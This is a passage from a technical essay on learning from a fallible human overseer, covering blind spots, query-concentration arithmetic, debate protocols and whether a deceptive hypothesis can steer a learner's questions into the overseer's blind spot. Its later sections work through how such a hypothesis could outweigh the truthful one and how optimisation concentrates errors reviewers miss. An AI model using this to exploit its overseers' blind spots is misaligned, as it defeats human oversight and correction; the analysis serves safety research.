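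Repetition can even do harm if the learner treats errors as independent. Suppose it assigns each reply a 0.05 probability of being wrong. Each time the accountant approves the forged invoice, the odds in favour of a rule that pays it are multiplied by 0.95/0.05, or 19. Because the learner counts the same mistake as new evidence each time, three approvals multiply the odds by 6,859, enough to overturn initial odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of refusing.

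Asking a second accountant helps only where the two have different blind spots. Testing the learned rule on new claims won't reveal the problem if the same accountant supplies the test answers.

### Learning from answers that stay wrong

Angluin and colleagues studied unreliable answers partly because of a failed experiment. Lang and Baum had tried to train a neural network to recognise handwritten digits using an algorithm that generated its own images for people to label. It tended to produce images such as a blur halfway between a 5 and a 7, and people labelled them very inconsistently.

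Angluin and colleagues studied *persistent* errors, where the same question always gets the same answer. This is the harder case, because a learner that gets different answers to the same question can at least tell that something is wrong. A method that handles persistent errors also handles inconsistent ones, since the learner can store the first answer it gets to each question and never ask that question again.

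Their learner can ask two kinds of question. In a *membership query*, it picks an input and asks for the correct answer. In an *equivalence query*, it proposes a complete rule and receives either confirmation or a counterexample, an input on which the rule is wrong. The replies to equivalence queries are always correct, but an adversary picks a limited set of inputs on which every membership query gets a wrong answer.

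Angluin and colleagues prove that, with these assumptions, a learner can recover the correct rule exactly if it is a *monotone DNF* rule. Such a rule lists alternative combinations of required features, such as "pay if there is a receipt and a signature, or if there is prior approval". For a rule with m alternatives over n features and ℓ inputs with wrong answers, their algorithm needs on the order of m + ℓn equivalence queries and mn² + ℓn³ membership queries.

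They also give a general method for making an existing query algorithm tolerate such errors:

1. Run the algorithm as if every answer were correct, and keep a record of the answers.
2. When a counterexample contradicts an earlier membership answer, discard everything except the counterexamples and start again.
3. From then on, take the answer for any input among the counterexamples from that list instead of asking about it.

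Each restart exposes at least one new wrong answer, so the number of restarts cannot exceed the number of inputs with wrong answers. The method needs a concept class in which adding a short list of exceptions to any rule gives another rule in the class that is not much longer. Finite automata, which are simple machines that read a string one symbol at a time, have this property.

These results are hard to apply to a human overseer for two reasons. First, the work of learning grows with the number of inputs that get wrong answers, which can be enormous even when b is small. Suppose claims have 100 yes-or-no features, all combinations are equally likely, and the accountant errs whenever ten particular features are present. Then b is about 0.001, but the blind spot contains 2⁹⁰ inputs, or about 10²⁷. Second, someone has to answer the equivalence queries correctly, and an overseer who can't recognise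 a forged invoice can't offer it as a counterexample to a rule under which it would be paid.

An overseer who admits ignorance can be far more useful than one who answers wrongly. Angluin and colleagues show this with a construction that can be illustrated by an office with 20 staff, four of whom may approve payments. A register has one entry for each of the 4,845 possible groups of four, and only the entry for the real group is valid. The learner has to find the group and its entry. If the overseer may say "I don't know" about up to four people but is otherwise correct, the learner can ask about all 20, which leaves at most 2⁴ = 16 groups to test with equivalence queries. If the overseer may instead give wrong answers, they can answer "no" to every question, and the learner gains no information. The counterexample to each proposed group can be that group's own register entry, which rules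 out no other group, so the learner may need 4,844 queries.

Errors or gaps at random places are easier to handle, even when they are persistent. Angluin and Slonim's *Randomly Fallible Teachers* shows that a learner can identify monotone DNF rules when half its membership queries are expected to yield no information, using on the order of mn² queries on average. Ron and Rubinfeld learned finite automata despite high rates of random persistent errors by using the answers to related questions to correct one another. A blind spot is harder to correct this way if the related questions also fall inside it. If the accountant trusts a convincing letterhead, other invoices with that letterhead will also get through.

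In *Learning with Unreliable Boundary Queries*, Blum, Chalasani and colleagues (1997) study errors that cluster near the boundary between positive and negative examples. Membership queries there may get incorrect or "don't care" replies, but natural examples never come from that region, so in the terms used here the blind spot has b = 0. They show how to learn the intersection of two halfspaces and several subclasses of monotone DNF rules in this setting. Wrong answers can mislead the learner during training, but errors confined to the boundary region do no harm afterwards. Forged invoices do reach the office, so its blind spot has b above zero and errors there matter.

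### Two explanations for the same answers

A blind spot also creates an *identification problem*, because even unlimited answers from the overseer may not determine which rule is correct. In the earlier example, the assistant's accountant approves the forged invoice from an unknown supplier. A *truthful hypothesis* gives the correct answer even in the blind spot, while a *human-imitating hypothesis* predicts what the overseer will answer, mistakes included. The learner can explain the same approval by combining the truthful hypothesis with a faulty accountant or the human-imitating hypothesis with a faultless one.

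| | Taxi fare | Minibar bill | Train ticket | Invoice from unknown supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Truthful hypothesis, faulty accountant** | | | | |
| Correct answer | pay | refuse | pay | refuse |
| Accountant's predicted answer | pay | refuse | pay | pay |
| **Human-imitating hypothesis, faultless accountant** | | | | |
| Correct answer | pay | refuse | pay | pay |
| Accountant's predicted answer | pay | refuse | pay | pay |

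The two explanations predict the same answers, so no answer is evidence for one over the other. If the learner starts with odds of three to one for the truthful explanation, the odds are still three to one after a million questions. Without assuming that the accountant is faulty, the assistant had to count the approval of the invoice as evidence against the truthful hypothesis, and so it eliminated H1.

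The argument applies to any rule c and any blind spot B. Let c′ be the rule that agrees with c outside B and gives the opposite answer inside it, which Angluin and colleagues call c "with exceptions" B. Every answer matches c′ whether c is correct and the overseer errs on B, or c′ is correct and the overseer never errs, so no choice of questions can distinguish the two cases. This follows from the definitions, not from a published theorem about AI oversight, but the same ambiguity appears in Angluin and colleagues' proof. Between restarts, everything their learner has seen is consistent with the target with exceptions, and only a correct counterexample can reveal the difference.

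The two cases here are indistinguishable however small b is, whereas Kearns and Li's two worlds become indistinguishable only when the malicious error rate reaches ε/(1 + ε). A small b still limits the error on natural inputs, because choosing c′ when c is correct gives an error of exactly b.

Advance information about the correct rule can break the tie. For example, if the office is known to treat all unknown suppliers alike, and the accountant has refused a clumsily forged invoice from one of them, then c′ cannot be correct. Evidence from outside the overseer can also break it, such as a later police report that the supplier does not exist. Otherwise the choice depends on the learner's prior. A prior that favours short descriptions may favour either explanation. The truthful explanation must describe both the correct rule and the accountant's mistakes, while the other need only describe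 the accountant's answers. If the truthful explanation is ten bits longer, such a prior gives it about a thousandth of the other's weight.

### Imitation and oversight

Whether the tie matters depends on the learner's target. In *imitation*, the target is the overseer's own answer. Paying the forged invoice is then right by definition, because the accountant would have paid it, and the human-imitating hypothesis is correct. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's learner imitates, so their guarantee that it will resemble the overseer doesn't require the overseer to be competent.

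In *oversight*, the target is a fact that the overseer is supposed to report, such as whether the office owes the money. The overseer's answer is then a measurement that can be wrong, and Kosoy's rule depends on it being right.

Let e be the probability, on natural inputs, that the learner's answer differs from the overseer's. With yes-or-no answers, the learner is wrong wherever it differs from the overseer outside the blind spot or agrees with the overseer inside it. Its true error therefore lies between |e − b| and e + b. With e = 0.01 and b = 0.03, it is between 2% and 4%. Collecting more answers can reduce e to zero, but the true error is then b. To get below b, the learner has to disagree with the overseer inside the blind spot, which counts as an error when it is scored against the overseer's answers.

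Random mistakes affect the two targets differently. Suppose the accountant wrongly refuses a tenth of all train tickets, at random. A learner that reproduces the accountant's behaviour exactly also refuses a tenth of them. A learner that treats the answers as noisy measurements can follow the majority and pay them all, which makes it more accurate than the accountant. Neither learner improves on the accountant's handling of forged invoices.

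Imitating a flawed overseer can still be acceptable when the harm from the overseer's mistakes is known. A firm that has covered the losses from its accountant's errors for years can expect an accurate imitator to make about the same errors at about the same rate, as long as the mix of claims does not change.

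## Why wrong answers can be common among queries and rare among inputs

When the learner asks only about claims on which there is disagreement, the accountant sees a different mix of claims from the office's usual mix. An accountant who errs on very few of the office's claims can therefore err on a large share of the learner's questions.

### The concentration ratio

Let D be the disagreement region and μ(D) the probability that a natural input falls in it. Suppose inputs arrive independently from μ and the learner asks about every input in D and no others. The *query distribution*, the distribution of inputs that reach the overseer, is then μ restricted to D and rescaled. The overseer answers wrongly when the input also lies in the blind spot B, so the share of wrong answers among the queries is

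μ(B∩D) / μ(D).

The probability of the overlap B∩D is at most that of B (which is b) and at most that of D. The share of D that lies in B is therefore at most b/μ(D), and at most 1.

Suppose the accountant is wrong on 0.5% of claims, and the plausible hypotheses disagree on 1% of claims, including all the ones the accountant gets wrong. Out of 100,000 claims, the assistant settles 99,000 alone and asks the accountant about the 1,000 on which the hypotheses disagree. The accountant gets 500 of those wrong, so half of the answers the assistant receives are wrong, even though the accountant's error rate across all claims is only 0.5%.

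This is elementary conditional probability applied to an overseer's blind spot. Awasthi, Balcan and Long (2013) use the same division in *The Power of Localization for Efficiently Learning Linear Separators with Noise*, which studies a learner that concentrates on a narrowing band of borderline examples. They show that if the malicious error rate is η overall, the effective rate inside the band can rise to the order of η divided by the band's width.

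The higher rate matters most for a learner that eliminates a hypothesis after one contradiction, as Kosoy's rule does. If the accountant answered ten randomly chosen claims, the correct hypothesis would survive with probability 0.995¹⁰, or about 95%. With ten disagreement queries from the example, that probability would be 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand.

The truthful hypothesis and the human-imitating hypothesis give different answers exactly on B, so while both remain plausible, all of B lies inside D and the share of wrong answers among queries is b/μ(D). This overlap requires no deception, although a deceptive hypothesis might also be able to cause it. If D were independent of B, disagreement would not concentrate errors, because μ(B∩D) would equal b × μ(D) and the accountant would err on 0.5% of queries, as on other claims.

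### How learning raises the ceiling

As a learner eliminates hypotheses, the disagreement region shrinks and the maximum possible share of wrong answers rises. With b fixed at 0.5%, the figures per 100,000 claims are as follows.

| μ(D) | Queries | Most that can get wrong answers | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100,000 | 500 | 0.5% |
| 10% | 10,000 | 500 | 5% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 500 | 50% |
| 0.5% | 500 | 500 | 100% |
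| 0.1% | 100 | 100 | 100% |

D can shrink quickly. *Rates of convergence in active learning* (Hanneke, 2011) analyses a method by Cohn, Atlas and Ladner that keeps every hypothesis consistent with the answers so far and queries only inputs on which those hypotheses disagree. If some hypothesis fits all the answers, μ(D) halves after each batch of roughly θd queries, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here d is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension and θ is the *disagreement coefficient*. For each r, the hypotheses that differ from the best one on at most a fraction r of inputs have their own region of disagreement, and θ is the largest ratio, over all r, of that region's probability to r. Each halving of μ(D) doubles the ceiling until it reaches 1.

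This focus on D also makes asking on disagreement efficient. Hanneke points out that the difference between two hypotheses' error rates can be 1/μ(D) times as large inside D, so it takes fewer answers to tell which one is worse. Wrong answers can become more frequent by the same factor.

A spending limit shows both effects. Suppose claims are spread evenly between €0 and €1,000, and the office should refuse every claim of €600 or more, but the accountant misremembers the limit as €605. The blind spot is the claims from €600 up to €605, so b is 0.5%. Each hypothesis is a possible limit. For rules of this kind θ is 2, because limits within r of the correct one can disagree about claims up to r on either side of it.

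Once the accountant has paid a claim for €595 and refused one for €605, the plausible limits lie between those amounts. This disagreement region covers 1% of claims, and half of the answers there are wrong. Suppose the learner next asks about a claim for €602, and the accountant says to pay it. That answer eliminates every limit up to €602, including the correct one. The learner then asks only about claims between €602 and €605, where every answer is wrong. It ends with a limit close to €605 and an error of about 0.5% on natural claims.

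### Natural and induced questions in debate

The same gap between inputs and queries appears in *AI debate*, a proposal in which two AI systems argue about a claim before a human judge. The debaters split the claim into smaller ones until they reach one that the human can judge directly. In theoretical models, the full argument is a large computation that consults the human at many points, and debate is a way to check that computation without running all of it.

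In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post for the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, Irving (2025) asks what such a computation may assume about human mistakes. His candidate assumption, *Claim G*, is that the human is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from a distribution μ, though nobody knows which ones. Here ε is an upper limit on b, not a target accuracy.

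Irving then distinguishes two distributions that μ might stand for. One is the natural distribution, which might be the questions people normally receive. The other is the *induced distribution*, the questions that reach the human once the debaters have learned to play well. He warns that debaters might concentrate their questions on "some alien distribution" that falls mostly within the small fraction of questions that people answer wrongly. Claim G could then hold for natural questions while most of the human's answers in the debate were wrong. For a learner that asks on disagreement, the query distribution corresponds to the induced distribution.

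Debate differs in how the questions arise. The learner selects its queries from inputs that arrive anyway, so an input can be at most 1/μ(D) times as common among queries as among all inputs. The learner can estimate μ(D) from unlabelled inputs, as Hanneke notes, and then calculate the maximum rate of wrong answers among queries for any assumed b. Debaters compose their questions and may ask something that nobody would normally ask. No similar cap applies, so even an overseer with b = 0 could be wrong about every question in a debate.

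*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how much depends on the human's final answer. A debater, Alice, defends a claim that is true if most of the published papers on a subject are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says 66 qualify. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 are misdescribed. Her opponent, Bob, picks one of the 66 at random for the human to examine. The paper he picks is misdescribed about 26% of the time, and ten independent rounds would include at least one misdescribed paper about 95% of the time.

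Now suppose that all 17 contain a statistical flaw that the human can't recognise. The human approves whichever one Bob picks, so Alice escapes however many rounds they play. Those 17 papers might be a tiny fraction of everything the human could be asked to judge. Li and colleagues' theorems don't cover this case, because they treat the human as an oracle whose answers about the smallest claims are correct by definition.

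In a forum comment, Irving attributes the difficulty to the underlying computation. If people are systematically biased, the computation could give an unsafe result even if someone ran every step of it, so a debate that reproduced it faithfully would be unsafe too. A protocol might partly address this problem by tolerating certain systematic errors, but *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) leaves such protocols to future work.

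The limit on errors can also be stated directly over the questions the human receives, as *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) does for a system with a single AI prover. A computation is ε-robust if its output stays the same when at most a fraction ε of the answers to its own queries change. For example, a 5%-robust computation that asks the human 1,000 questions can tolerate up to 50 wrong answers. An overseer with b = 0.5% would get about five wrong if the questions were typical, but could get far more than 50 wrong if they cluster in the blind spot. Chen and colleagues suggest rephrasing questions or taking a majority vote among several people, but neither corrects a blind spot that the wordings or the people share.

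### Estimating how often the overseer is wrong

All of these limits require an estimate of the overseer's error rate. Irving wants assumptions about people that experiments can check. In a comment on the post, Wei Dai asked how an experiment could check ε when many of the questions have no source of correct answers to compare with the human's.

Irving replied that a team with more expertise and time can sometimes give better answers, which provide some information about ε if μ is known, though he said μ is hard to know. Otherwise, developers could set ε by raising the number of errors the protocol must tolerate until the system stops making progress on a task such as safety research, then lowering it slightly. He admitted that this option "isn't amazing".

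The slower team can reveal only the mistakes it doesn't also make. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues) warns that evaluators' biases can cause systematic errors in the oversight of more capable AI models. Extra time may not remove a bias that the whole team has, so the team's estimate of b can be too low. The other reply is to set ε at the error rate the developers can tolerate, which may be lower than the overseer's actual error rate.

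Where better answers do exist, checking queries takes far fewer of them than checking natural inputs. Suppose the disagreement region covers 1% of claims and the office wants to be 95% sure that at most 10% of the accountant's answers to queries are wrong. If it relies on the ceiling b/μ(D), it must show that b is at most 0.1%, which takes about 3,000 randomly chosen claims with no error found. If it checks randomly chosen queries instead, about 30 with no error found are enough. If the disagreement region covers only 0.01% of claims, the office needs about 300,000 claims but still only about 30 queries. But the result of the query check applies only to the query distribution at the time, which changes as the learner eliminates hypotheses.

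### Counting errors against all inputs

Average accuracy can stay high even when a large share of queries get wrong answers. As long as claims keep coming from μ, only a fraction b of them fall in the blind spot, however the learner selects its questions. In the example, the 500 wrong answers are half of the 1,000 queries, but the learner can count them as a share of all 100,000 claims, which is only 0.5%.

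Suppose the office knows that b is at most 0.5%. The learner keeps each hypothesis until the accountant has contradicted it on more than 0.5% of all claims received, including those the learner settled alone, plus a small allowance for chance variation. The truthful hypothesis survives because the accountant contradicts it only in the blind spot. A learner that discarded any hypothesis contradicted on more than 5% of queries would discard the truthful one, which the accountant contradicts on half of the queries.

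Any surviving hypothesis then has an error of at most 2b, or 1%, plus the allowance for chance. The argument is the same as for adversarial label noise, and it applies here because the learner queries every input on which a surviving hypothesis differs from the truthful one.

With the spending limit, the accountant acts as though the limit were €605, so the learner keeps every limit from €600 to €610 as a candidate. It still asks about claims between those amounts, which make up 1% of the total, and half of the answers are still wrong. More answers can't narrow the range further. But the range includes the correct limit, so the learner is right about every claim it settles without asking. If the office follows the accountant's answers on the rest, the only mistakes are the accountant's own, on 0.5% of claims.

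Now suppose the learner must keep its error over all inputs below ε, which again means the target accuracy. If the learner is right outside D, its error inside D only has to be below ε/μ(D). When b is 0.5%, ε is 4% and μ(D) is 10%, concentrating queries in D can raise the share of wrong answers from 0.5% to 5%, but the permitted error also rises, from 4% to 40%. The learner can stop querying once μ(D) falls to 4%, because any hypothesis still in the plausible set then differs from the correct one on at most 4% of inputs. At that point the ceiling on the share of wrong answers is 12.5%, well below the 50% in the earlier example.

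Published algorithms use this larger denominator. Hanneke analyses one that estimates how much worse one hypothesis is than another inside the region, then multiplies the difference by the region's probability. Awasthi and colleagues prove that a learner of rules with a flat boundary can keep its error over all inputs below ε if the noise rate is below a constant times ε and the input distribution is well-behaved. Their result covers adversarial label noise, so it applies to a fixed blind spot whose probability is small enough.

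### When the inputs respond to the learner

The average-case argument fails if the inputs stop coming from μ. Forgers who discover that their invoices get through may send more of them. If forged invoices rise from 0.5% to 5% of claims, the accountant contradicts the truthful hypothesis on 5% of claims, and a learner with an allowance of 0.5% discards that hypothesis. If no kind of input becomes more than K times as common as before, the blind spot's probability is at most K × b, but using this bound requires some reason to trust the value of K. In Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's setting, where each action can affect everything that follows, there may be no fixed μ.

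In a conversation, an AI system's answers can influence what the human asks next. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a protocol in which a person accepts a language model's claim only after it passes a series of checks, each with a limited chance of passing a false claim. Because the model can steer later questions, the protocol requires that limit to hold after every possible dialogue history. A limit that held only on average over typical conversations wouldn't be enough, because some conversation could still lead to a question in the person's blind spot, where the check passes the false claim every time.

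Training and review can have a similar effect without any conversation. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimisation pressure concentrates an AI agent's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Suppose an agent makes 100 kinds of mistake and its reviewers can recognise 90. If training removes all 90, the agent makes fewer mistakes overall, but its reviewers can't recognise any of those that remain.

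Influence can also enlarge the blind spot. Roger Dearnaley, another commenter on Irving's post, observed that people err more when they are tired, rushed or manipulated, and that manipulation can produce errors in a chosen direction. So a value of b measured when the accountant is rested may be too low for the same claims when the accountant is tired or has just read a persuasive message from the supplier.

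### When rare inputs carry most of the harm

Average accuracy is also a poor measure of safety when a few inputs matter far more than the rest. Suppose the 500 forged invoices are for €20,000 each and the other 99,500 claims are for €100 each. An assistant that pays every forged invoice and makes no other mistake judges 99.5% of claims correctly. But it pays €10 million on forgeries, and the other claims total €9.95 million, so the blind spot covers just over half of the money claimed.

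If a single error would be catastrophic, the number of inputs matters too. If b is one in a million, a system that follows the overseer's wrong answers has about a 63% chance of making at least one such error over a million independent inputs.

Some debate protocols therefore offer a guarantee for each question. The earlier prover-estimator protocol ensures honest answers only on average over a distribution of questions, so it can fail on a small fraction of them, possibly including the most important ones. Li and colleagues prove that, for any question, each run of their protocol exposes a false claim with probability at least ρ⁻ᵈ. Here d is the number of times the debaters split the claim, and ρ limits how sensitive each step of the argument may be to errors in its parts. In the example of the 99 papers, ρ is about 4. With d = 3, each run then has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing the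 false claim, and about 190 runs are enough for 95% confidence, provided that the human judges the final claims correctly.

A limit on the human's average error doesn't guarantee a correct answer to any particular question. Dai illustrated this by replacing the human with an oracle that reports whether a computer program will ever stop. Two debaters disagree about one program, and a proposed rule lets one of them overwrite a small fraction ε of the oracle's answers. Only a tiny fraction of the answers bear on that program, so the debater could overwrite all of them and stay within the limit. Irving's replies dealt with how to choose ε and did not address this example.

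## Whether a deceptive hypothesis can steer the queries

A learner's questions can cluster in the blind spot simply because its hypotheses differ there, but a deceptive hypothesis might also cause this clustering on purpose. Alignment researcher Abram Demski raised this possibility in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*. He objected that if a learner asks the human when its hypotheses disagree, those hypotheses control when it asks, so one of them could pick moments when it expects the human's answer to be poor.

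No published source appears to work this worry out step by step. As an argument, it needs five premises:

1. The deceptive hypothesis can predict where the overseer will answer wrongly.
2. It can cause a query by disagreeing with another plausible hypothesis, and avoid causing one by agreeing.
3. Inputs in the blind spot arrive by themselves, or the learner's actions can bring them about.
4. A wrong answer costs the truthful hypothesis weight and costs the deceptive one nothing.
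5. These losses add up until the learner ignores the truthful hypothesis.

If all five hold, the learner loses the only hypothesis that was right in the blind spot. In the example of the accountant who approves every forged invoice, the truthful hypothesis rejects forged invoices and the deceptive one approves them. Suppose the learner assumes that each of the accountant's answers has an independent 1% chance of being wrong. An answer then has probability 0.99 under a hypothesis that predicts it and 0.01 under one that doesn't, so whenever two hypotheses predict different answers, the accountant's answer changes their odds by a factor of 99.

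### Predicting the overseer's mistakes

A detailed model of a person would have little prior weight, but a hypothesis can predict the person's mistakes without storing one. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, made a similar point about neural networks in the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. A network can work out a complicated deceptive plan while it runs, even if the plan isn't stored in its weights. A short program could likewise infer the accountant's weaknesses from earlier answers. For example, once the accountant has approved one forged invoice with a convincing letterhead, the program can easily predict that they will approve the next.

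The hypothesis doesn't have to predict every mistake either. It can agree with the truthful hypothesis on most claims and depart from it only where a mistake is very likely. Each time it correctly guesses that there will be a mistake, its odds relative to the truthful hypothesis are multiplied by 99, and each incorrect guess divides them by 99, so it gains if more than half of its guesses are right. Nine correct guesses and one incorrect one raise its odds by a factor of 99⁸, or about 9 × 10¹⁵. Under Kosoy's rule, a single incorrect guess would rule the hypothesis out, although a single correct one would be enough for it to beat the truthful hypothesis.

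This strategy would fail if the errors were random. If the accountant made mistakes on a random 1% of claims, a hypothesis that predicted a mistake would be wrong 99 times out of 100. The first premise therefore holds only for errors that follow a pattern, as those in a blind spot do.

### Causing a query at no cost

In the comments on *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, Cohen argued in reply to Demski that a malign hypothesis can cause a query only by making a wrong prediction, after which the learner discards it. The hypothesis can therefore send at most one signal, through the timing of its error. Choosing one step out of about a million conveys roughly 20 bits. Cohen wrote out the step number 469,712 in binary and asked what a reader could possibly do with it. If several hypotheses together encoded a longer message, any hypothesis outside the group could disrupt it, and the learner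 could add a one-in-a-million chance of a random query at every step.

Demski was not reassured, because he regarded the query as an output channel and assumed that a sufficiently intelligent adversary could exploit any such channel. Cohen accepted this assumption as a cautious way to choose research problems but not as an estimate of the danger, since a 20-bit channel might well be safe even though an unlimited one is not.

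Cohen's argument works when the hypothesis that causes the query gets the overseer's answer wrong. In the blind spot, the deceptive hypothesis disagrees with the truthful one and predicts what the overseer will actually say. The learner therefore keeps it, and it can cause another query on the next forged invoice. Random queries don't restore the truthful hypothesis's odds against the deceptive one. They leave those odds unchanged outside the blind spot, where both hypotheses predict the same answer, and each one inside it divides them by another factor of 99.

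The deceptive hypothesis has less control than the second premise suggests, because it can't prevent queries that other hypotheses cause. As long as a human-imitating hypothesis and the truthful one are both plausible, the learner asks about every input in the blind spot, whatever the deceptive hypothesis predicts. If the deceptive hypothesis made the same prediction as the truthful one on a forged invoice, the learner would still ask, and both hypotheses would lose weight. The deceptive hypothesis's predictions determine whether the learner asks about a forged invoice only when no human-imitating hypothesis is plausible.

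### Reaching the blind spot

If inputs arrive independently from μ, a hypothesis cannot affect how often they fall in the blind spot. On average, it takes 5/b inputs to get five in the blind spot, which is 1,000 inputs when b is 0.5% and five million when b is one in a million. In the latter case, a learner that handles only 10,000 inputs has about a 1% chance of meeting even one. For a learner that runs indefinitely, rarity only delays the problem. Until then, the deceptive hypothesis does no worse than the truthful one, because the two agree on all inputs outside the blind spot.

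Actions could shorten the wait, but if a learner acts alone only when its plausible hypotheses agree, any one of them can block an action. A deceptive hypothesis therefore can't make the learner take an action that the others rule out. It can still change the relative likelihood of actions that the overseer might take anyway. Cohen described this in the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* as a way for a treacherous model to gain something when it can't escape detection.

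Suppose an accountant's assistant uses the learner that Cohen and colleagues designed. It can ask suppliers to send invoices by post, which forgers find easier, or through a secure portal. The accountant would choose each option half the time, so the true model gives both a probability of 0.5. A deceptive model gives "post" 0.7 and "portal" 0.3. The learner uses the lower of the two models' probabilities for each action, so it chooses "post" with probability 0.5 and "portal" with probability 0.3. With the remaining probability of 0.2, it asks the accountant, who picks either one equally often. The assistant ends up requesting invoices by post 60% of the time instead of 50%.

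This influence is temporary, because the deceptive model fits the accountant's replies slightly worse than the true one does. After 100 such queries, or about 500 decisions, the deceptive model's weight relative to the true model has typically fallen by a factor of about 6,000. One commenter in the same thread pointed out that the veto doesn't block effects a program might have on the world through the physical side effects of running it, such as heat or electrical activity, instead of through its predictions.

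### How quickly the truthful hypothesis loses

Suppose the truthful hypothesis starts with a thousand times the weight of the deceptive one. Each time the accountant approves a forged invoice, the odds in favour of the deceptive hypothesis rise by a factor of 99.

| Forged invoices approved | Deceptive : truthful |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 : 1,000 |
| 1 | 1 : 10 |
| 2 | 9.8 : 1 |
| 3 | 970 : 1 |
| 4 | 96,000 : 1 |
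| 5 | 9.5 million : 1 |

After two answers, the deceptive hypothesis has about ten times the weight of the truthful one, and after five it has more than a million times the weight.

These figures depend on the learner's false assumption that the errors are independent. If the learner knew that all five approvals came from the same weakness, it could count them as one piece of evidence, and the truthful hypothesis would still lead by about ten to one. But the learner would have to recognise which claims share a cause. The deceptive hypothesis could also use two unrelated weaknesses, such as forged letterheads and duplicate invoices, and it would then be ahead even if the learner counted each weakness only once.

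The fifth premise seems to conflict with the proof by Cohen and colleagues that the true model probably never leaves the learner's top set. Cohen's reason, given in the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, is that the inverse of the true model's weight never rises in expectation. For example, suppose the accountant's errors really were independent, with a 1% error rate, and a rival disagreed with the truthful hypothesis about a claim. The rival's odds would be multiplied by 99 with probability 0.01 and divided by 99 with probability 0.99, so the average multiplier would be 0.01 × 99 + 0.99/99 = 1. Odds that don't rise on average have at most a one-in-a-million chance of ever reaching a million times their starting value.

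In the blind spot, the multiplier is 99 every time. The truthful hypothesis, with its 1% error rate, does not give the correct probabilities of the overseer's answers, so it is not the model the theorem protects.

Keeping lighter hypotheses helps only a little. If the learner ignores hypotheses with less than a millionth of the weight of the heaviest one, the truthful hypothesis drops out after five wrong answers. Lowering the cut-off to a millionth of a millionth only raises that number to eight. In Cohen and colleagues' learner, lowering α by the same factor of a million would multiply the bound on querying by at least 10¹⁸.

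Once the learner ignores the truthful hypothesis, that hypothesis can't cause the queries that would restore its weight. It can regain weight only if another plausible hypothesis disagrees with the deceptive one about a claim that the accountant judges correctly.

### One wrong answer under Kosoy's rule

Under Kosoy's rule, the first wrong answer permanently removes the truthful hypothesis, however much weight that hypothesis has. If only deceptive hypotheses remain and they agree, they determine every later answer without a query.

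An obvious change is to give every hypothesis k + 1 lives and take one away each time a reply contradicts it, so that the true hypothesis survives k wrong replies. Kosoy's sketch doesn't include this change, but the earlier counting argument extends to it. As before, m is the upper limit on the malign hypotheses' prior weight, and p is the lower limit on the true hypothesis's prior weight.

- While the survivors weigh more than 2m in total, each reply contradicts at least a quarter of their weight. Add up each survivor's weight multiplied by its remaining lives. This sum starts at no more than k + 1, and each query removes at least a fraction 1/(4(k + 1)) of it. The stage therefore ends within about 4(k + 1) × ln((k + 1)/2m) queries.
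- Once the survivors weigh 2m or less, at most 2m/p of them remain. Each query takes at least one life, so at most 2(k + 1)m/p further queries follow.

When m/p is large, the second stage dominates and the bound grows by a factor of about k + 1. With m = 0.1 and p = 0.001, the original rule needs at most about 200 queries. Tolerating ten wrong answers raises the bound to about 2,400.

In return, the truthful hypothesis survives until the eleventh blind-spot answer, after about 2,200 claims if b is 0.5%. To keep it for 100,000 claims, the learner would have to tolerate about 500 wrong answers. The bound is then slightly more than 100,000 queries, so it no longer guarantees any saving over asking about every claim, though the learner might ask far fewer questions in practice.

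### What the deceptive hypothesis gains

Removing the truthful hypothesis doesn't by itself give the deceptive one control. The deceptive hypothesis and a human-imitating one both predict the accountant's wrong answers, so those answers never change the odds between them. If the human-imitating hypothesis is still plausible when the deceptive one departs from the accountant's judgement, the two disagree and the learner asks the accountant.

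Suppose the learner ignores any hypothesis whose weight is less than a millionth of the largest. The table shows the weights of three hypotheses relative to that of the deceptive one.

| Stage | Truthful | Deceptive | Human-imitating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 1 | 0.01 |
| After five blind-spot answers | 0.0000001 | 1 | 0.01 |
| After the deceptive hypothesis departs once from the accountant's judgement | 0.00001 | 1 | 0.99 |
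| After it departs twice | 0.001 | 1 | 98 |

The departures in the last two rows concern claims outside the blind spot, such as paying a minibar bill that the accountant would refuse. Each time, the human-imitating hypothesis disagrees, so the learner asks and the accountant answers correctly. The deceptive hypothesis does no harm and loses a factor of 99. After the first departure, the truthful hypothesis is plausible again, because a learner that reweights hypotheses never removes one completely. Kosoy's rule would have removed the truthful hypothesis permanently, but the human-imitating hypothesis would still force the query if it had enough prior weight to be included at the start. Malign hypotheses have a total weight of at most m, so they can't outweigh an opposing answer by more than m.

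The deceptive hypothesis therefore gains very little freedom. It can get forged invoices paid without a query, because the human-imitating hypothesis would pay them too, but the accountant would have approved those invoices if asked. While the truthful hypothesis was plausible, its disagreement only triggered queries that the accountant answered wrongly. Losing the truthful hypothesis matters if the learner would otherwise have trusted it enough to refuse the invoices without asking, or if someone other than the accountant reviews disputed claims. It also matters if the accountant later learns to spot forgeries, because nothing would then prompt the learner to ask about them.

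The learner is much worse off if it has no good model of the human. Suppose the human-imitating hypothesis takes thirty bits more to describe than the deceptive one, and so has about a billionth of its weight. It starts below the cut-off and stays there, because both hypotheses predict every blind-spot answer. When the truthful hypothesis drops out, no plausible hypothesis disagrees with the deceptive one on any claim, inside or outside the blind spot.

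An approximate model of the human may also fall below the cut-off. Suppose one starts at a hundredth of the deceptive hypothesis's weight but fails to predict some of the accountant's mistakes. Each failure causes a query and divides the model's weight by 99, so three failures are enough. Demski described a similar danger in the comments on *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*. In his example, a learner imitates Sally, who has many unrelated opinions. A benign model happens to predict her opinion about flowers, while a malign one happens to predict her opinion about butter. If butter unexpectedly becomes important in Sally's life, the benign model may lose so much weight that only malign models remain in the top set.

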